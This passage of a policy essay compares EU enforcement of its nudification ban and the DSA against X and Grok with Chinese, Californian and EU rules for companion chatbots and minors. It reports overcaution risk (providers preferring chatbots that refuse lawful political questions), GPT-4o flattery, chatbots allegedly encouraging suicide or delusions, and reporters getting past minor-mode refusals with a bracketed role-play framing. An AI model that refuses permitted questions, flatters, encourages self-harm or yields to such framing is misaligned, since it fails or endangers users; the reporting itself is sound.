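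On December 3, one day into the ban, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That is too early to judge the ban, but some obstacles were foreseeable. In Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, a national communications regulator said the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities was not fully settled. The site operators may also be anonymous or outside the EU, which would make fines hard to collect.

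### New bans or better enforcement?

Supporters of the ban argued that existing law had a gap. Michael McNamara, who negotiated for Parliament alongside Kokalari, spoke of a perceived "lacuna in the law" (Euronews, 2026). Until then, EU law had dealt with deepfakes indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. McNamara also argued that the images mostly harm women and are meant to humiliate and degrade.

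Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more provisions when it has not vigorously enforced existing ones. X already had a duty to assess Grok and reduce the risks. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* adds that national criminal law, data protection law and civil claims for damages can also apply to such images. Vergnolle doubts that the Commission will succeed with disputed subjects such as disinformation if it cannot get results over child abuse material, which is clearly illegal.

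McNamara's argument is stronger for small websites. A nudification site with a million users does not have to write a DSA risk assessment, and before December 2026 the AI Act did not ban its main product. Prosecuting individual users would leave the tool available to everyone else.

For Grok, Vergnolle's objection is more convincing. The Commission already had the power to investigate X, demand documents and impose temporary measures, so the lack of a ban does not explain why the case is still open. The new ban may make a similar case easier to prove, because an authority can test whether a chatbot produces the images and whether its safeguards are adequate, whereas under the DSA the Commission has to evaluate a company's whole process for managing risk. But an authority still has to run those tests, and disputes about what counts as an adequate safeguard could take years.

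The DSA still applies alongside the ban, because the ban covers the AI system that makes an image and the person who uses that system, while the DSA covers the platform where the image spreads, even if someone made it with a tool elsewhere.

### The American censorship charge

American officials have criticised the DSA as online censorship. On September 24, 2026, the US Justice Department announced that it had asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes Brett Shumate, a senior department official, accusing the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against American companies outside its jurisdiction. The department also warned that the fine could affect other American companies that offer digital services in the EU.

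Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws that protect its citizens. He said the Commission enforces these laws objectively and has plenty of evidence, and that the court would decide. The claim about jurisdiction is hard to reconcile with X's subsidiary in Dublin and its many European users, though it may be stronger in relation to other companies in Musk's group.

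The censorship charge against this fine is weak. Two of the three breaches concerned information that X had made hard to obtain, and the fine did not punish X for any opinion it had published or refused to remove. The charge is also weak for Grok's images. In *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Bloomberg expected the investigation to bring more criticism from the White House, but American law restricts such images too. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

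Critics have a better argument about the DSA's rules on broader risks, which require companies to reduce harm to elections and public debate. These terms are vague, and the Commission judges afterwards whether companies have done enough. A provider that could be fined up to 6% of its turnover may prefer a chatbot that refuses lawful questions about candidates or immigration. Liu and colleagues expect Chinese companies to be overcautious for a similar reason, although the penalties and the forbidden subjects are very different.

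The DSA partly guards against this by requiring companies to consider freedom of expression and other fundamental rights, so OpenAI should also treat needless refusals as a risk. But needless refusals get much less attention than false information about an election, which can cause a scandal. The Commission would have to ask for evidence of both errors to keep companies from concentrating on the more visible one.

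The law also gives companies more protection than China's rules do. Companies don't need the Commission's approval before launching a chatbot, they can read and answer its findings before a final decision, and they can challenge that decision in an independent court, as X has done. These protections limit what the Commission can order, but a cautious company may still restrict its chatbot more than the law requires.

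## Rules for companion chatbots and young users

A companion chatbot plays the same character over time, such as a friend, a romantic partner or a dead relative. Lawmakers in China, the United States and Europe all worry that users, especially children, may come to depend on these chatbots, and that a chatbot may respond badly to someone who is thinking of suicide. The three approaches differ on political speech, but on companion chatbots they address the same behaviour, which makes them easier to compare.

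It is uncertain how common dependence is. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI rather than real people. The survey does not show whether chatbots caused this or whether lonely children were more likely to use them. Many users also report benefits. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites an American study in which nearly one in five adolescents and young adults had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and about 92% of those who had asked found it helpful. But users also liked GPT-4o's flattery, so users' approval is weak evidence that the advice was good.

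### What China's companion rules require

On April 10, 2026, the CAC and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, which took effect on July 15. These companion rules apply to services for the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and offer "sustained emotional interaction". Customer service, office assistants, teaching tools and similar services are exempt unless they offer such interaction.

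Providers must not aim to replace a user's social life or make users dependent. They also must not cater to users so much that it creates dependence or damages real relationships, a ban broad enough to cover flattery. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must remind users of any age to watch the time. If they notice signs of dependence, they must also prominently remind users that AI is writing the answers. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly without trying to prolong the conversation.

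If a user shows extreme emotions, the emergency rules require the chatbot to offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in danger, for example from self-harm, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must therefore ask for a user's age and a contact at registration.

No one under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors and switch them to a "minor mode" or apply other official safeguards. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and limit spending.

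A provider must assess its service and send the report to the CAC's provincial office when it launches a companion service or adds companion features. It must do so again after a major technical change, or when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the assessment before listing an app. These requirements are in addition to the general filing for generative AI. The assessment must cover emergency responses, hours of use and users' ages, but Just Security points out that it has no separate category for dependence. A provider could therefore report how long people use its app each day without examining whether they can stop.

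The article of the regulation that bans encouraging suicide also sets political limits. Most of these repeat the 2023 rules, but the article also names "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for challenges to its account of history. *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), published in the government newspaper Economic Information Daily, lists the political bans first, followed by self-harm. Repeating the older limits probably changes little for providers, but it means that the same officials judge a companion chatbot's political content and its treatment of children.

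### What changed from the draft

The CAC published a draft in December 2025 that differs from the final text in several important ways. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* contains an English translation of the draft.

| Subject | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with a list of exempt services |
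| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives; consent for other companions under 14 |
| User announces suicide | Human operator takes over; provider contacts guardian or emergency contact | Provider steps in with help and contacts guardian or emergency contact |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban |
| Training on conversations | Only with the user's separate consent | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
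| Fines set by the rules | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The change to the rule on training data helps companies most. Geopolitechs had warned that the separate consent it required would be almost impossible to obtain. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, correctly expected the CAC to soften or drop the requirement because nearly all Chinese AI companies train on users' conversations.

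Singer and Sheehan cite the legal scholar Jeremy Daum, who pointed out that the human takeover could make a crisis worse because a stranger would suddenly appear in a conversation the user thought was private. It would also have required a large staff. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, an app with 10 million weekly users would need operators for 15,000 people a week.

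The final text also drops parents' power to have their child's old conversations deleted. Geopolitechs had objected that a 16-year-old who had confided in the same companion for years could lose all those conversations because of one email from a parent. The final rules are stricter for minors, however, because a parent can no longer consent to a virtual boyfriend or girlfriend. The list of political bans also grew longer.

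The maximum fine applies only if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts it at about $30,000, which is very little for a large provider. The Chinese company MiniMax's companion apps, Xingye and Talkie, together earned $18.75 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Beijing Daily. That is about $69,000 a day, so the largest fine would cost them less than half a day's revenue, while an order to stop the service would cost them far more.

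### Large platforms closed their companions

It is still unclear when a conversation becomes "sustained emotional interaction". Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese technical standards, to apply the rules when a system meets two of three conditions: it actively recognises emotions, the results affect its answers, and it responds in a consistently empathetic style. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told Southern Metropolis Daily that providers also lack measurable limits for deciding when a user is addicted or needs human help.

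The largest companies avoided these questions by closing their companion features, which the rules did not require. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on June 30, 2026, and ByteDance and Alibaba removed them from Doubao and Qwen on July 15, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Zhang attributes the closures to users having created too many characters for the companies to check each one. Officials in Shanghai had already removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules.

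The closures affected adults, even though the ban on virtual partners does not cover them. Some had modelled their companions on dead relatives. In ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*, a user named Li compared losing a companion to a separation forced by parents.

ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Other users moved to apps such as Xingye and Zhumengdao, and Beijing Daily found companies advertising to attract them. Some users thus moved from general assistants to products whose income depends on emotional attachment. After a Beijing Daily reporter exchanged more than ten messages with a new character on Xingye, the app announced that the character had recorded "new secrets" and charged about 4 yuan to read them.

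### Tests of Chinese apps

On July 14, the day before the rules took effect, the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily published tests of ten companion apps' modes for minors in *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026). None fully prevented intimate role-play. Some characters at first refused to become the reporter's boyfriend or girlfriend, but agreed after the reporter added in brackets that time had passed and the two had grown fond of each other. When the reporter expressed extreme distress, only Zhumengdao displayed a crisis hotline, while the others offered simple comfort.

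Some safeguards improved the next day. Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) found that Maoxiang and Zhumengdao now displayed reminders after two hours. The apps EVE and MoMood required a name and identity number from adults, but Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao still let new users start without an identity check. When a reporter claimed to be 13 in a chat on Maoxiang, the app displayed a warning about minors, but the reporter could close it and continue.

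A month later, 羊城派's *初中生4个账号养“恋人”，情绪搭子“降智”像在收割，实测AI情感陪伴App* (2026), from a Guangzhou newspaper group, described similar gaps. On six of the eight apps tested, one tap dismissed the minor mode. The other two required identity details but no face scan. A girl in her last year of middle school had one minor account and three adult accounts, which she had opened with her parents' and sister's identity numbers. She spent two to three hours a day on the app during term and at least five during holidays, without her parents' knowledge.

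Journalists ran these small tests on different apps and did not report how often they repeated each attempt. The tests cannot show what share of minors get past the age checks, or whether a provider would call a guardian. But all three show that a child could easily pass for an adult, and many other protections for minors depend on the age check.

Officials have acted against some apps, often after publicity. In May 2026, a Hangzhou regulator had the app EchoMe removed from app stores after Southern Metropolis Daily reported on its sexualised characters. According to the newspaper, the CAC began a four-month campaign in July to protect minors online, which includes checks on minor modes and on AI characters with suggestive dialogue. That month, the newspaper still found a sexualised character described as a 16-year-old girl on another app it had criticised in the spring.

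### The American route

In the United States, parents' lawsuits came before most of the new rules. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged he had become deeply attached to a character that subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. This was the Florida case in which a judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

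In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November and still faced wrongful-death suits in 2026. Some concern adults. Singer and Sheehan mention one alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself.

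Also in August 2025, Reuters revealed internal rules for Meta's chatbots that permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romance after Reuters asked about them. Outsiders could not object to these rules until someone leaked them, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec is public and open to criticism.

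In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. The agency uses such orders to gather information, not to allege wrongdoing. According to Just Security, the orders had led to no new rule, settlement or enforcement action nearly a year later.

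California acted sooner with SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026. The law requires providers of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Providers must also have a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If a provider knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break, and it must take measures against sexually explicit material. Someone harmed by a violation can sue for up to $1,000 per violation (SiliconANGLE, 2025) or for the actual damage, whichever is greater.

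From July 2027, companies must also report to California each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count will include only the cases a company noticed, so a low number could mean that few users were in danger or that the software missed many of them.

New York has a similar law, which requires regular reminders for users of all ages. Oregon's and Washington's laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027, also restrict some tactics that keep minors attached to a chatbot, such as messages in which it pretends to feel abandoned. Just Security argues that American law, preferably federal, should treat dependence as a danger in itself, for adults too. The objection is that the same conversations may comfort one lonely adult and isolate another, and a broad ban on emotionally engaging answers would be hard to defend under the First Amendment.

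Companies sometimes go further than the state laws require. Character.AI first limited open-ended conversations for users under 18 to two hours a day, then ended them in November 2025 and offered interactive stories instead. Meta announced in January 2026 that it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

OpenAI estimates users' ages and may place likely minors in a version of ChatGPT that restricts romantic role-play and depictions of self-harm. In acute cases, its staff may alert parents who have linked their account to their child's and, in rare cases, the police. These changes followed lawsuits and bad publicity, so they were not purely voluntary, but no federal rule prevents OpenAI from reversing them.

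In a test done before these changes, 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT answers to prompts about subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and drugs contained harmful content, the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported in August 2025. This suggests why the changes were necessary, but it does not show how well ChatGPT protects teenagers today or whether OpenAI complies with SB 243.

### What European law covers

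The EU has no law specifically for companion chatbots. The AI Act requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Its other most relevant rule bans systems that manipulate people or exploit weaknesses such as those linked to age, if this distorts their behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Geopolitechs argues that a companion designed to hook users or push vulnerable people towards self-harm would clearly break this ban. That is plausible for self-harm, but an app that keeps a teenager talking until midnight is a much harder case, because an authority would have to show both distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm.

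Companion chatbots used in sensitive areas such as education can also count as high-risk once the high-risk rules apply. An ordinary companion app is not on the high-risk list, but the Commission can add new uses to it.

OpenAI's yearly risk assessment of ChatGPT under the DSA will have to cover minors and mental well-being, but no company has to do such an assessment for a dedicated companion app. Apps on which users publish characters for others may count as online platforms under the DSA. Companies that run online platforms have a general duty to protect minors, unless they are very small. Privacy regulators can also intervene, as Italy's did against Replika, but only over how a company handles personal data.

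No EU-wide law specifies when chatbots must give reminders, prescribes how they must respond to a suicidal user or bans virtual partners for minors. In November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents consent, but its resolution is not binding. Individual countries may have stricter rules.

### One teenager under three sets of rules

A hypothetical 15-year-old girl talks to a virtual boyfriend from eight until midnight every night. At half past nine one evening, she writes that she wants to hurt herself.

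| | China | California | EU-wide law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual boyfriend | Banned for minors | Allowed, with limits on sexual content | No specific ban |
| Four hours of use | Reminder every two hours, at any age | Reminder every three hours, if the provider knows she is a minor | No reminder required |
| Mention of self-harm | Encourage her to seek help; if the danger is clear, step in and contact her guardian | Refer her to a crisis service | No specific response required |
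| Main enforcement | CAC and other agencies | Lawsuits by injured people | Regulators, under several general laws |

In China, an age check that worked would have kept her from having this companion. In minor mode, Zhumengdao would have stopped her after 40 minutes and Xingye at ten o'clock. The provider's software should detect her message at once, and her parents could hear about it that evening. But if she registered with her mother's identity number, the app would treat her as an adult. At ten she would get a reminder, which she could close, and the provider would call whichever emergency contact she had entered. Officials would learn of such cases only through a complaint or a later review or inspection.

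If a girl in California tells a companion chatbot that she is thinking about suicide, the provider's software should notice the message and display a crisis line, whatever age she has given. The state's law, SB 243, does not require anyone to tell her parents. ChatGPT might alert them if they had linked their account to hers, and Character.AI should no longer give her access to such a chat. If she came to harm, her family could sue, and a court might examine the conversation months or years later.

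In the EU, her protection that evening would depend mostly on the company's own safeguards. If she used ChatGPT, OpenAI's yearly assessment should list conversations like hers as a risk, and an auditor or the Commission might then notice that the safeguards were inadequate. Nobody would be required to contact her family. If she used a small companion app, there would not even be an assessment.

An earlier alert can be worse, because software can mistake song lyrics, jokes and fiction for signs of danger. Suppose 0.15% of an app's million weekly users are really in danger, the share OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT. A detector that recognises 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would find 1,350 people in danger and raise 9,985 false alarms, so only about one alert in eight would be correct. Showing a crisis number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but calling a parent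 at night could reveal a secret, frighten a family or, if the parent is causing the child's distress, put the child in more danger. China's rules limit this risk by requiring the call only when the danger is clear, but they leave each provider to decide when that is.
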